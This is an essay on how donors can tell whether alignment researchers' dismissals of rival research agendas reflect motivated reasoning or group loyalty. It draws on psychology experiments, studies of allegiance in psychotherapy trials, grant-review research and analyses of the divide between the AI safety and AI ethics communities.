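Dividing money between research agendas is hard, and people can get it wrong without wanting any particular answer. But when donors hear someone dismiss rivals' work as worthless, they often suspect that the speaker wanted it to be. Psychologists have studied motivated reasoning for decades and still disagree about how to tell when it has happened.

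### Wanting the right answer and wanting a particular one

The standard account is *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), which counts any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning as a motivation and separates two kinds. People with an accuracy goal want the correct answer, whatever it is, so they use the beliefs and methods that seem most appropriate. People with a directional goal want one particular answer, so they use the beliefs and methods most likely to produce it. "Motivated reasoning" usually refers to reasoning with a directional goal.

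People with a directional goal still can't believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade an impartial observer, and if they can't, they often have to accept the unwelcome conclusion. The bias affects which memories and ideas they draw on to build that case. A student who hopes to do well at university may remember more past successes than failures and invent a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She doesn't notice that she also knows enough to argue the opposite. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from other psychologists, calls this an "illusion of objectivity".

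An alignment researcher who wanted rival work to be worthless would need reasons to think so, and would have little trouble finding them. Almost any current method might fail in a system far more capable than today's, and nobody can yet test whether it would. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) review the research in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* and report that motivated reasoning seems especially common when information is ambiguous.

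They also point out that one person can have both kinds of goal. Somebody who expects AI to kill everyone has a strong reason to want the truth about which research helps, but may also badly want their last ten years of work not to have been a waste. Caring about accuracy helps only under certain conditions. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others were less prone to several biases, but only if they knew they would have to do so before they saw the evidence. Accuracy goals also did little when people had no better method to switch to, and anyone comparing alignment agendas may well be in that position.

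Expertise may not help either. Some of the studies that Hutmacher and colleagues cite link scientific reasoning ability to less motivated reasoning, while others find that people with this ability use it to defend what they already think. Carter and McKenna, in *Skepticism Motivated*, cite a study in which politically knowledgeable people were the most biased, but also evidence that experts escape the bias when they judge questions within their own field. The camps disagree about what their field is, so it is unclear whether this exception applies to them. If a theorist dismisses machine-learning experiments, for example, her critics would say she is judging work outside her expertise.

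### Other explanations for a harsh verdict

Suppose a researcher at a small theoretical institute reads fifty papers from other camps and concludes that none addresses the hard problem. She may have concluded this because she wanted to, but there are at least four other explanations.

She may have started from different beliefs. If she was already fairly sure that good behaviour breaks down when a system becomes much more capable, she would find the same fault in paper after paper, including her own institute's.

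A researcher's opinion may also explain her choice of job. People who think only theory can solve alignment apply to work on theory. A survey would then find theorists far more dismissive of experiments than other researchers, even if nobody had changed their mind after being hired. The same question of which came first applies to the allegiance effect, the tendency of studies comparing treatments to favour the one their authors prefer. But a belief formed honestly can become harder to give up once a person's salary and most of her friendships depend on it, so showing that the belief came first doesn't rule out a motive for keeping it.

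A researcher who calls rival work worthless may be exaggerating on purpose. Perhaps she thinks it is worth a tenth of her own and writes "worthless" because the milder claim wouldn't attract any money. In that case, she would give a friend the milder claim if asked in private. A motivated reasoner would tell the friend the same thing she tells donors, because she believes it.

A researcher may also have a conflict of interest that doesn't affect her judgment. Her institute gains if donors believe her verdict on a rival agenda, but she might have reached the same verdict if the institute had stood to lose.

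A researcher is engaged in motivated reasoning if her sincere verdict would change when her wishes changed and her information stayed the same. Nobody can rerun her career with different wishes, so observers usually rely on a much weaker sign, which is that she judges unwelcome work more harshly than welcome work.

### Why harshness doesn't reveal a motive

Jonathan Koehler looked for this sign among scientists in two studies published in 1993. In the first, 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences rated research more highly when its results agreed with their beliefs. The second used a real controversy. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the paper, Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, asking each to evaluate an invented telepathy experiment. Versions of the experiment differed in whether they found evidence of telepathy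 and whether their methods were good or poor, for example in how the experimenters randomised the trials and kept the sender apart from the receiver.

About 74 parapsychologists and 39 sceptics replied. Both groups gave better ratings to experiments whose results they agreed with. The sceptics did this somewhat more, but only about ten of them rated each version, and the difference between the groups was only marginally significant. The sceptics' written comments distinguished good methods from poor ones more than their ratings did. They criticised the good methods less, while the parapsychologists criticised both equally.

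The study shows that scientists judge the quality of an experiment partly by its result. But people with no wishes at all might do the same, as an invented example shows. Suppose a sceptic and a believer both think, before seeing the result, that an experiment has an 80% chance of being sound. The sceptic gives telepathy a 1% chance of being real and the believer gives it 90%. A sound experiment finds telepathy 80% of the time if it is real and 5% of the time if it isn't, while a flawed one finds it half the time either way. Both people apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Their confidence that the experiment was sound then changes as follows:

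| Reader | If the experiment finds telepathy | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 32% | 88% |
| Believer | 85% | 69% |

The believer and the sceptic each trust the experiment more when its result agrees with them, and the sceptic's trust depends on the result more than the believer's does, as in Koehler's data. Neither is being unfair. If telepathy almost certainly doesn't exist, an experiment that appears to detect it probably let information leak by ordinary means.

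An alignment researcher who strongly expects a method to fail has reason to look harder for mistakes in a paper that reports success. Reviewers who are harsh on rivals and easy on allies may be looking where they expect to find errors. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, call this the observational equivalence problem. They found that most of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change would look the same if everybody wanted the truth but trusted different sources.

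Druckman and McGrath do distinguish motivated reasoning from the pursuit of accuracy. In their model, people who want accuracy may distrust a source, but don't rate a piece of evidence as weaker because it contradicts what they already believe. The sceptic in the example rates evidence as weaker for this reason without wanting any particular conclusion, so this seems to be the wrong way to tell the two apart. Hutmacher and colleagues report that some philosophers and psychologists think it rational to expect more flaws in arguments against a well-founded belief, while others think people should judge a study's methods without regard to its conclusion. As the reviewers note, the first view works only if the belief really was well founded.

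Strong prior beliefs justify suspecting a paper of hidden faults, but not misjudging what it plainly describes. In both of Koehler's studies, participants' agreement with a result affected their overall impressions of quality more than their ratings of specific features. This is consistent with honest suspicion, but also with motivated reasoning, because vague ratings are easier to skew.

Having a prior belief also doesn't justify counting it twice. A camp might judge fifty rival papers to be poor largely because it already believes the approach can't work, and then cite their poor quality as evidence that it can't, even though the papers have added almost nothing to the case. People can make this mistake sincerely and with no stake in the outcome, but it would make a dismissal look far better supported than it is.

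### Experiments that can isolate a motive

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise the two most common kinds of experiment. In one, people read about identical methods that lead to either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, as Koehler's subjects did. In the other, they read identical information endorsed by either their own party or the opposing party. Even with random assignment, changing the conclusion or the endorsement also changes how believable the information is. If people react differently, they may be responding to their wishes or to that difference in plausibility.

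One remedy is to compare people who know a study's result with people who don't. Celniker and Ditto did this in *Of preferences and priors*, which reports four studies with 4,010 participants. They asked people separately what they believed about a policy and whether they supported it, then had them judge the methods of a fictitious study. Hutmacher and colleagues summarise the results as showing that beliefs and wishes both contributed to the bias, but they warn that asking about the two separately may not disentangle them, since people sometimes believe something because they want it to be true, or vice versa.

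A neater solution is to give people information that should have no effect on them. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) first asked Americans factual questions with numerical answers, such as the murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. They gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their number, and estimated the chance that the message came from a source that was always right rather than one that was always wrong.

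In Thaler's model, a person's estimate has three parts:

log odds that the source is truthful = log prior odds + log [P(message if truthful) / P(message if untruthful)] + φm

Here m is how much the person would like the message to be true, and φ is how much such wishes affect their reasoning. The first number was the person's own midpoint, so to them both sources are equally likely to say "higher", and the ratio in the middle is 1, with a logarithm of 0. Someone with φ = 0 should trust both messages equally, however strong their political beliefs are, because the midpoint already reflects those beliefs.

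Of the people who finished the study, 987 passed Thaler's checks, and 897 of those preferred one party to the other. These 897 rated messages that suited their party as 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The effect appeared on eight of nine political topics, and Thaler replicated it with new participants a year later. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, trust fell between these two levels. People also tended to be wrong in the direction they preferred, so on the political topics they trusted the lying source 6 points more than the honest one.

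Some participants may have answered carelessly at first and moved towards their real opinion only when the second screen made them think again. Thaler can't fully rule this out, but found that participants spent no longer on welcome messages than on unwelcome ones.

The bias was modest. Average trust was about 57%, so the gap implies trust of roughly 62% for welcome messages and 53% for unwelcome ones. Liking a message had about the same effect as seeing a piece of evidence 1.2 times as likely to appear if the source was honest as if it was dishonest. Acting once, a bias of this size wouldn't turn a fair opinion of rival research into a judgment that it is worthless. But researchers form their opinions of other camps over many years, and if the bias acted separately on each of ten pieces of evidence, it would multiply the odds by about six.

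Few real arguments come with a source that is always right or always wrong. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, designed a test that works with ordinary political information. It checks whether the order in which people learn things affects their final beliefs, which it shouldn't. If learning one fact gives people a reason to want a certain answer, they may interpret everything they learn afterward differently, and then the order will affect what they end up believing.

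In their first study, people read about ballot propositions that had real supporters in both parties. Before reading reasons for or against a proposition, some people learned which party's politicians supported it, while others learned this afterwards. People found reasons more persuasive when those reasons fitted their existing opinion, and an endorsement from their own party influenced them more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. Earlier researchers might have taken either result as a sign of motivated reasoning. But the endorsements had no more influence when they came first, so the study provides no evidence that party loyalty changed how people read the reasons.

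The second study left out the parties and told people to argue for or against a proposition. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those told to argue for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those told to argue against it. When people knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Having to make a case could explain the 7%, but the rest depends on when people learned their side, which suggests that knowing it affected how they read. Little and Nunnari found some signs of this in the opinions people gave as they went along, though they thought of that analysis only after seeing the data.

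Thaler found a clear effect of party loyalty, while Little and Nunnari found none. This may be because Thaler asked about questions on which the parties had long disagreed, whereas the ballot propositions had support from both. The theory that party loyalty distorts reasoning still has defenders, including Williams (2023) in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*. Little and Nunnari's second study is probably more relevant to the alignment dispute than their first, because people who publish dismissal claims are arguing for a side, as are those who publish replies.

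### How to run these tests on alignment researchers

The order test would transfer fairly directly. An experimenter would need research plans that most participants hadn't seen, each with genuine supporters in two rival camps. Every participant would read the same results and objections. Two groups would learn that members of their own camp supported the plan, one before reading and the other afterwards. Two more groups would learn about supporters from the rival camp, again either before or after reading. Everyone would then give the plan a quality weight. A supporter's name can reasonably affect this number, since researchers know whose judgement they trust. But if the name matters more when it comes first, learning it early has affected how they read the plan. A second version would tell people to write a case for or against funding the plan, and vary whether they learned their side before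 or after reading.

The main obstacle is that the field is small. Even if all of the roughly 1,000 alignment researchers took part, split evenly into four groups, and each gave one yes-or-no verdict on a single plan, a difference between orders would need to be about 18 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Little and Nunnari found a difference of only about five points. Asking for a number instead of a yes or no and having each person judge many plans would help, but it would take a lot of busy researchers' time.

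Thaler's test needs far fewer people. The questions would need numerical answers that some camps would like to be high and others low, such as how often a model trained on human feedback behaved as intended in an unfamiliar setting, or how many of twenty attempts to defeat a monitoring method succeeded. The experimenter would write down beforehand which answer each camp was likely to prefer. If 100 researchers each answered nine questions and their answers varied about as much as those of Thaler's subjects, the standard error would be around 1.8 points, small enough to detect a 9-point bias easily.

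Alignment researchers would be awkward subjects for this, however. Many of them know Bayes' rule well, and anyone who sees that the message is uninformative can give the same answer every time. The order test would be harder for them to see through. Both tests would also measure the average bias of a group, so they couldn't show whether a particular author's dismissal was sincere or correct. If both camps were equally biased, donors would still have to find out whose work was better.

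### What a suspected motive does to a claim

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a mistake known as the genetic fallacy. But donors often have little evidence except a researcher's word, and the researcher's motives can affect how reliable it is.

Take an invented case in which a donor gives a dismissal claim a 20% chance of being true before hearing from anyone. A camp that would benefit from the claim would make it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. After hearing the camp make it, the donor should give it a probability of

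(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%.

A disinterested judge is more cautious, and would make the claim with probability 0.7 if true and 0.1 if false. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.14 / 0.22, or about 64%, that the claim is true when the judge makes it. The camp is more likely than the judge to make the claim when it is true, but six times as likely as the judge to make it when it is false.

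| Speaker | Chance of making the claim if it is true | Chance if it is false | Probability after hearing the claim | Probability if the speaker declines to make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interested camp | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| Disinterested judge | 0.7 | 0.1 | 64% | 8% |
| Camp whose interest changes nothing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% | 3% |

How strongly a verdict counts as evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances in its row. The camp in the last row has as much to gain as the camp in the first, but its verdict is slightly stronger evidence than the disinterested judge's. A donor who discounts every interested party by the same amount will therefore sometimes ignore the best source available. An interested camp's refusal to call a rival agenda worthless is also quite informative, because the camp had a reason to call it worthless.

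The calculation doesn't depend on why a camp would make a false claim 60% of the time. The cause could be wishful thinking, deliberate exaggeration, an honest mistake, or that only people who already believed the claim joined the camp. The result is 27% in every case. So a donor who only wants to know how far to trust the camp's word doesn't have to solve the psychologists' hardest problem. The cause matters more to someone who wants a better answer from the same people. Asking in private may work if the camp is exaggerating, but it won't help if the camp has convinced itself.

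A camp's claim that rival work is worthless can justify a donation even after the donor discounts it for self-interest. In the earlier example of a camp of 20 in a field of 1,000, one more member looked 50 times as valuable if all rival work was worthless. A donor who gives that possibility a 20% chance, and otherwise counts everyone equally, should value the newcomer at about 11 times the headcount figure. Hearing the claim from the interested camp raises this to about 14, and hearing it from the disinterested judge raises it to about 32. Most of the 14 in this example comes from the donor's initial 20%, so the donor should check carefully how they arrived at that number.

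People sometimes contradict their own camp. Eidels (2023), in *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, asks whether a result should carry extra weight when it supports a theory that its author didn't previously support. By the reasoning above it should, provided that the author was especially unlikely to report it if it was false. Suppose a researcher in the large rival camp would call her own camp's work worthless with probability 0.3 if it were worthless and 0.02 if it weren't. Hearing her say so would raise the donor's probability from 20% to 79%. She would have to say it while she still had something to lose, because people who have already moved to a new camp have a new interest to protect.

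This discounting doesn't apply to an argument that the donor, or someone the donor trusts, can check directly. If a critic claims that a plan for making AI safe assumes the problem is already solved, readers can look for that assumption in the plan, and the critic's salary has no bearing on whether it is there. The same is true of a proof or a repeatable experiment.

A motive can still influence which arguments people hear. In Little and Nunnari's second study, people made more use of information that helped their side, and more so when they knew their side while reading. A camp might publish ten sound objections to a rival method and leave out five equally good reasons to expect it to work. A donor who checks all ten should accept them, but shouldn't conclude that the method has nothing in its favour. Researchers who use the method are the obvious people to ask, since their interest in defending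 it makes them likely to know the missing reasons.

Carter and McKenna argue that motivated reasoning can leave a belief unjustified even when it is true and the believer has good evidence for it. Their example is a student who accepts sound climate science only because everyone around him approves of it, and would have rejected it in a different household. He has good reasons available, but his belief doesn't depend on them. A junior researcher could likewise dismiss rival agendas only because her camp does. Her arguments may be excellent and deserve a hearing, but a donor can learn little from her conviction, because she would have been just as convinced in another camp.

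### The objection that anyone can make this accusation

Charges of motivated reasoning are easy to make and to reverse. If theorists gain from calling experiments worthless, experimenters also gain from calling them useful. People who warn about AI may enjoy the importance this gives them, and people who build it may prefer to think they are creating something wonderful. Critics of such charges say that an explanation this flexible explains nothing. Little and Nunnari notice the same pattern in politics, where each side is often confident that it is reasoning properly and the other is biased.

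The objection succeeds against anyone who uses the charge to settle the dispute. Pointing out that theorists have a motive doesn't show that experiments are valuable, and an experimenter who thinks it does has committed the genetic fallacy in his own favour. But the charge could also be true of both sides. Suppose a rival camp would deny the dismissal claim with probability 0.9 if it were false and 0.6 if it were true. If the donor hears one camp make the claim and the other deny it, and neither is reacting to the other, the two statements cancel exactly and the donor's probability for the claim goes back to 20%. The donor now knows that counting assertions is useless and that paying for an independent check would be better.

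One camp's motives may be stronger than the other's, in which case their accusations of motivated reasoning wouldn't cancel out. To show such a difference, an accuser needs evidence of what each camp stands to gain and how often each has been wrong in its own favour. A story about what someone might like to believe isn't enough, because one can be told about anyone.

Little and Nunnari's experiments show that an accusation of motivated reasoning can be tested. The accusation failed for party endorsements, where many people would have expected it to hold, but it held up when they told people which side to argue for before giving them anything to read.

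## Group loyalty in judgements of research

Alignment researchers usually become attached to a camp through years of shared offices, shared vocabulary and friendship. They may then be prone to in-group bias, which means judging people or work more favourably because they come from one's own group. This bias doesn't require personal gain. A retired theorist who no longer needs grants could still read a former colleague's paper more generously than an equally good paper from a rival camp.

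People can also favour an approach without caring who uses it. In a draft paper, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), the economist Danielle Li quotes a neurotoxicologist who reviewed grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH): "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science." This is close to a dismissal claim about the rest of medicine. The reviewer may have wanted more money and attention for the speciality, or may have found it more interesting than anything else, as specialists often do.

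Most studies of these biases measure how close a judge is to a subject or method, which is easier to observe than loyalty to colleagues. Their results therefore mix in-group bias with a preference for one's own kind of work, and often with self-interest.

### Rival schools of psychotherapy

The fullest evidence comes from studies of the allegiance effect in psychotherapy, where supporters of rival schools test each other's treatments and measure patients' symptoms. Maddox and Berle (2024), in *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, describe several ways the effect could arise. Researchers who believe in a treatment may compare it with a weak alternative, train its therapists for longer, pick more skilful therapists to deliver it, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. They could do most of this without noticing.

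Few researchers declare an allegiance. Maddox and Berle cite a review of 1,198 trials in which 793 showed signs of allegiance, but researchers disclosed it in only 25. People who study allegiance therefore usually infer it from the published paper. One seven-item scale adds a point if an author developed or advocates the treatment, for example, and another if its therapists got more training than those giving the other treatments. It subtracts a point if the researchers removed an important part of the treatment. This method could mistake enthusiasm that followed a good result for an earlier allegiance. However, Maddox and Berle describe an older study that compared authors' current papers with their previous ones and found no significant difference in allegiance.

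*Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. It found an average correlation of 0.262 between researchers' allegiance to a treatment and the outcome. Squared, this means allegiance accounts for about 7% of the variation in results, which can still be a large gap between supporters' and rivals' trials. If supporters and rivals of a treatment each ran half the trials, and the treatment won half of them overall, a correlation of 0.262 would mean it won 63% of its supporters' trials and 37% of its rivals'. The association was similar across treatments, patient groups and ways of measuring allegiance.

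Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tested whether researchers prefer certain treatments because those treatments work better. They looked only at treatments they considered equally effective, which were different versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). If allegiance merely reflected real differences between treatments, it should have had no association with the results, but it explained 12% of their variance in 29 comparisons from 20 studies.

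This is good evidence against the innocent explanation, but the effect on patients may have been small. The results of the 29 comparisons didn't differ much, so 12% of the variance was a small amount. The test also assumes that the treatments really were equally effective. Supporters of a treatment may also deliver it more skilfully, in which case their patients did get better, but because of the therapists rather than the treatment.

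*Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (2011), a meta-analysis of 79 comparisons of treatments for depression or PTSD, found a stronger association between researchers' allegiance and their results in studies with weaker methods. This would be expected if allegiance distorts results, because better methods leave less room for distortion. It is harder to explain if researchers are simply good at recognising which treatments work better.

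*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) examined a different set of 30 meta-analyses, covering 240 trials. Most of these trials compared a therapy with a waiting list or usual care, so they show how researchers treat their own therapy more than how they treat a rival's. The table compares a therapy's apparent benefit in trials by researchers with an allegiance to it and in trials by researchers without one. A ratio above 1 means that the therapy did better in trials by researchers with an allegiance.

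| Trials | Relative odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.31 | 1.03–1.66 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.07 | 0.85–1.34 |
| An author developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists | 2.39 | 1.15–4.99 |
| Researchers checked that therapists delivered the therapy as intended | 0.99 | 0.62–1.56 |
| Researchers made no such check | 1.54 | 1.01–2.35 |

The effect was largest where the inventor of a therapy also trained or supervised the people delivering it, and it disappeared where someone checked how they delivered it. But the last two intervals overlap so much that the difference between them could be due to chance. The overall figure is also an average of very mixed results. In 12 of the 30 meta-analyses, the therapy did better in trials by researchers who had no allegiance to it.

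### Reviews that found little or no effect

Maddox and Berle looked for an allegiance effect in 20 trials of cognitive processing therapy, a structured treatment for PTSD, and didn't find one. In the 17 trials that compared the therapy with another active treatment, each extra point of allegiance was associated with an increase of 0.07 standard deviations in the therapy's advantage (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.19). They conclude that there is currently no evidence that allegiance has unduly influenced this literature.

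Seventeen trials are too few to distinguish no allegiance effect from a substantial one. Authors favoured the therapy over its competitors by an average of 0.88 points on the allegiance scale, and the therapy outperformed its competitors by 0.25 standard deviations. The estimated effect of 0.07 per point would account for 0.06 of that advantage, or about a quarter, while the top of the interval would account for two thirds. The result also does not contradict the 2012 study of trauma-focused therapies, since only two of the 20 studies in that analysis included cognitive processing therapy.

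Maddox and Berle also review conflicting results. A 1999 study attributed 69% of the variance in outcomes to allegiance, far more than later work has found. A review of cognitive therapy for depression found that allegiance predicted half of the variation in studies before 1987, but found no strong effect in more recent ones. One clinical trial ran at two sites whose researchers had different allegiances, and patients at both did equally well. One meta-analysis found that mindfulness treatments beat other established treatments, but a reanalysis found no advantage where researchers had no allegiance or a balanced one.

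In the 2013 overview, Munder and colleagues found that the size of the association varied with the meta-analysts' own belief that allegiance biases research. That belief may have led them to make choices that produced larger effects, or finding large effects may have led them to the belief. Munder's group had itself argued in 2012 that allegiance should count as a cause of biased results. The effect probably still exists, since many teams have found it, but 0.262 shouldn't be treated as an exact measure of its size.

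### Grant reviewers who know the work

Grant reviewers are a closer comparison to people who dismiss a rival agenda than psychotherapy researchers are, because reviewers only judge what others propose, while psychotherapy researchers help produce the results they favour. But the reviewers who might be biased towards a piece of work are often the ones who understand it best.

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) measured both effects at the NIH. According to the 2013 draft, Li used almost 100,000 grant applications and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Scientists tend to cite good work, so these applicants might have deserved better scores anyway. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by equal numbers of reviewers but different numbers of permanent committee members,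 who have more influence than temporary ones.

Li also needed a measure of quality that didn't depend on who won a grant. Applicants for these large grants have often nearly finished the research they propose, and they usually publish it even if the NIH turns them down. So Li counted citations to articles that came out too soon for the grant to have affected them.

A reviewer who knows the subject should help strong applicants and hurt weak ones, whereas a reviewer who is biased towards the subject should help both. Li found signs of both knowledge and bias. Each additional permanent committee member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. Having such a member also made the committee over 50% more sensitive to quality, according to *When the Experts Are Biased*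 (2013), Kellogg Insight's account of the draft.

The committees did slightly better with the biased experts than they would have without them. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's estimate that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. The estimate depends on citations being a fair measure of quality. In alignment, a large camp whose members cite one another could score well on this measure even if its work led nowhere. Li also warned that bias can do harm that such figures don't capture, because researchers who expect reviewers to dislike their field may put less effort into their work there.

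*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports a different result from an experiment at an American medical school. The experimenters recruited 142 researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of 150 short proposals for research on endocrine-related disease, which produced 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them. The experimenters measured how close each proposal was to a reviewer's own work by comparing the standard medical keywords for the proposal with those for the reviewer's publications.

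In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about 1.1 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 10, than the most distant reviewers did. The gap was 0.86 points, with a standard error of 0.33, in the strictest analysis, which allowed for differences between individual reviewers and proposals. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more of a proposal's faults. They doubt that self-interest explains the pattern, because reviewers who were protecting or promoting their own territory should have reacted in the same way to proposals close to their own work and to proposals close to established research. Instead, reviewers marked down proposals close to their own work but preferred those close to established research over highly novel ideas.

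In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) looked for the same pattern in ordinary reviews, where reviewers knew the applicants' names. They analysed 1,450 evaluations in which 1,044 reviewers assessed 725 biomedical applications and rated their own expertise. In a presentation of the results, Gallo (2016) said that reviewers with more expertise tended to be harsher, though the seniority of the reviewer and applicant also mattered. Hiding the names therefore can't fully explain why Boudreau's experts were harsh and Li's were generous.

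The difference in how the studies measured closeness may matter more. Li's reviewers had cited the applicant, so they had already found the person's work useful. Boudreau's reviewers worked on similar topics, and two people can study the same topic while thinking little of each other's methods. A shared subject is therefore a poor guide to loyalty in alignment, where two researchers who both study how to supervise very capable AI could be close colleagues or rivals.

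Boudreau's results also make sweeping dismissals a little harder to explain. Reviewers rated work far from their own more favourably, perhaps because they couldn't see what was wrong with it. Unfamiliarity alone therefore wouldn't predict that a theorist would think nearly all machine-learning experiments are worthless. She might be biased against them, have a strong prior belief that the whole approach fails, or be right. The preference for familiar ideas affects small camps too. If reviewers mark down unusual proposals regardless of merit, an unorthodox agenda may look worse to the rest of the field than it is.

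### Two communities that rarely write together

These studies made no comparable measurements for AI safety, but other researchers have looked at how separate its communities are. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied the division between AI safety, which they associate with control of advanced systems and catastrophic risk, and AI ethics, which is more concerned with present harms such as discrimination. They used keyword searches and a language model to narrow 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then mapped who had co-written papers, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection.

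In one study, 83.1% of collaborations between AI safety and AI ethics researchers stayed within one field. Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and for ethics the figure was 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both because each cross-field collaboration counts against both fields but appears only once in the total. If the same researchers had chosen partners at random while keeping the same number of collaborations, about half would have stayed within one field, so the separation is fairly strong.

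It is also less complete than it sounds. These percentages are exactly consistent with a count that leaves out authors whose papers contained terms from both fields, who made up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller also counted the pairs of researchers linked by a chain of up to five collaborations. Such chains linked 16.9% of pairs with one person from each field, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random. But the chains linked only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers were further from one another than from safety researchers. With chains of up to seven collaborations, the gap between the fields was no longer statistically significant.

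This separation doesn't prove bias. People write papers with those who share their skills, employer or city, and a chemist who never works with a historian may still value history. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured collaboration, not every form of intellectual exchange. They also describe substantive disagreements that could keep the fields apart. Some ethics researchers think speculation about extinction diverts money and attention from people AI is already harming, while critics of ethics research complain that its recommendations are too vague for engineers to use.

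Separation removes some chances to correct a mistaken opinion. Co-authors see the failed experiments and abandoned ideas behind a published result, and can explain why a method that looks naive isn't. People who never work with the other side have to judge it from its papers and its reputation among their friends. In Li's terms, they lose much of the information that comes with closeness but may keep their bias.

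The study provides less evidence about the camps within alignment, because Roytburg and Miller excluded forums and preprints, where much of agent foundations appears. The rival camps also argue with each other far more directly than these figures might suggest, as they did in the comments on Soares's survey of research plans.

### Unfamiliar ideas

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some evidence about how well AI experts outside the safety community know that community's ideas. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 experts took the survey. About 9% were safety researchers. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as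 staying switched on. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than people, and a third for the alignment problem. The abstract states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well.

Respondents who knew these concepts worried more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But most of the correlations were weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

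Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The reverse is also plausible, since people who think the risk is imaginary have little reason to read about it. Field gave participants one of four short texts, including one by Aschenbrenner, and their opinions barely changed. A short reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. Safety researchers were less familiar with some standard machine-learning concepts. That finding is tentative because the sample included only about ten of them, but sceptics and safety researchers probably both have gaps in their knowledge.

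These answers concern risk, and most respondents weren't asked to judge anybody's research agenda. But they show that an outsider may have a low opinion of alignment work while knowing very little about it. A donor looking for a neutral judge can't assume that any competent machine-learning researcher will do.

### A field with its own forums

The safety community has become insular partly by choice. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that many alignment researchers publish first, or mainly, on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Forum, a researcher has to earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. This gives existing members considerable power to decide what counts as good alignment work.

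David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish at the usual machine-learning conferences. They tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. The first answer is the most worrying for anyone who relies on their opinion of other people's work, because it suggests that they don't expect to learn much from researchers they haven't met.

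There are better reasons for the arrangement. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. Reviewers at these conferences are often overworked. The forums also host quick and detailed technical arguments that are rare elsewhere. Safety researchers didn't create the separation alone. Krueger said most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently, so group loyalty may have distorted judgements in universities as well.

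This separation can lead researchers to repeat existing work. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream research and reinvent its methods. Such newcomers could sincerely tell a donor that nobody had worked on a problem because they hadn't found the earlier research. The donor would then get the same inflated estimate of neglectedness that bias would produce, though the cause would be ignorance.

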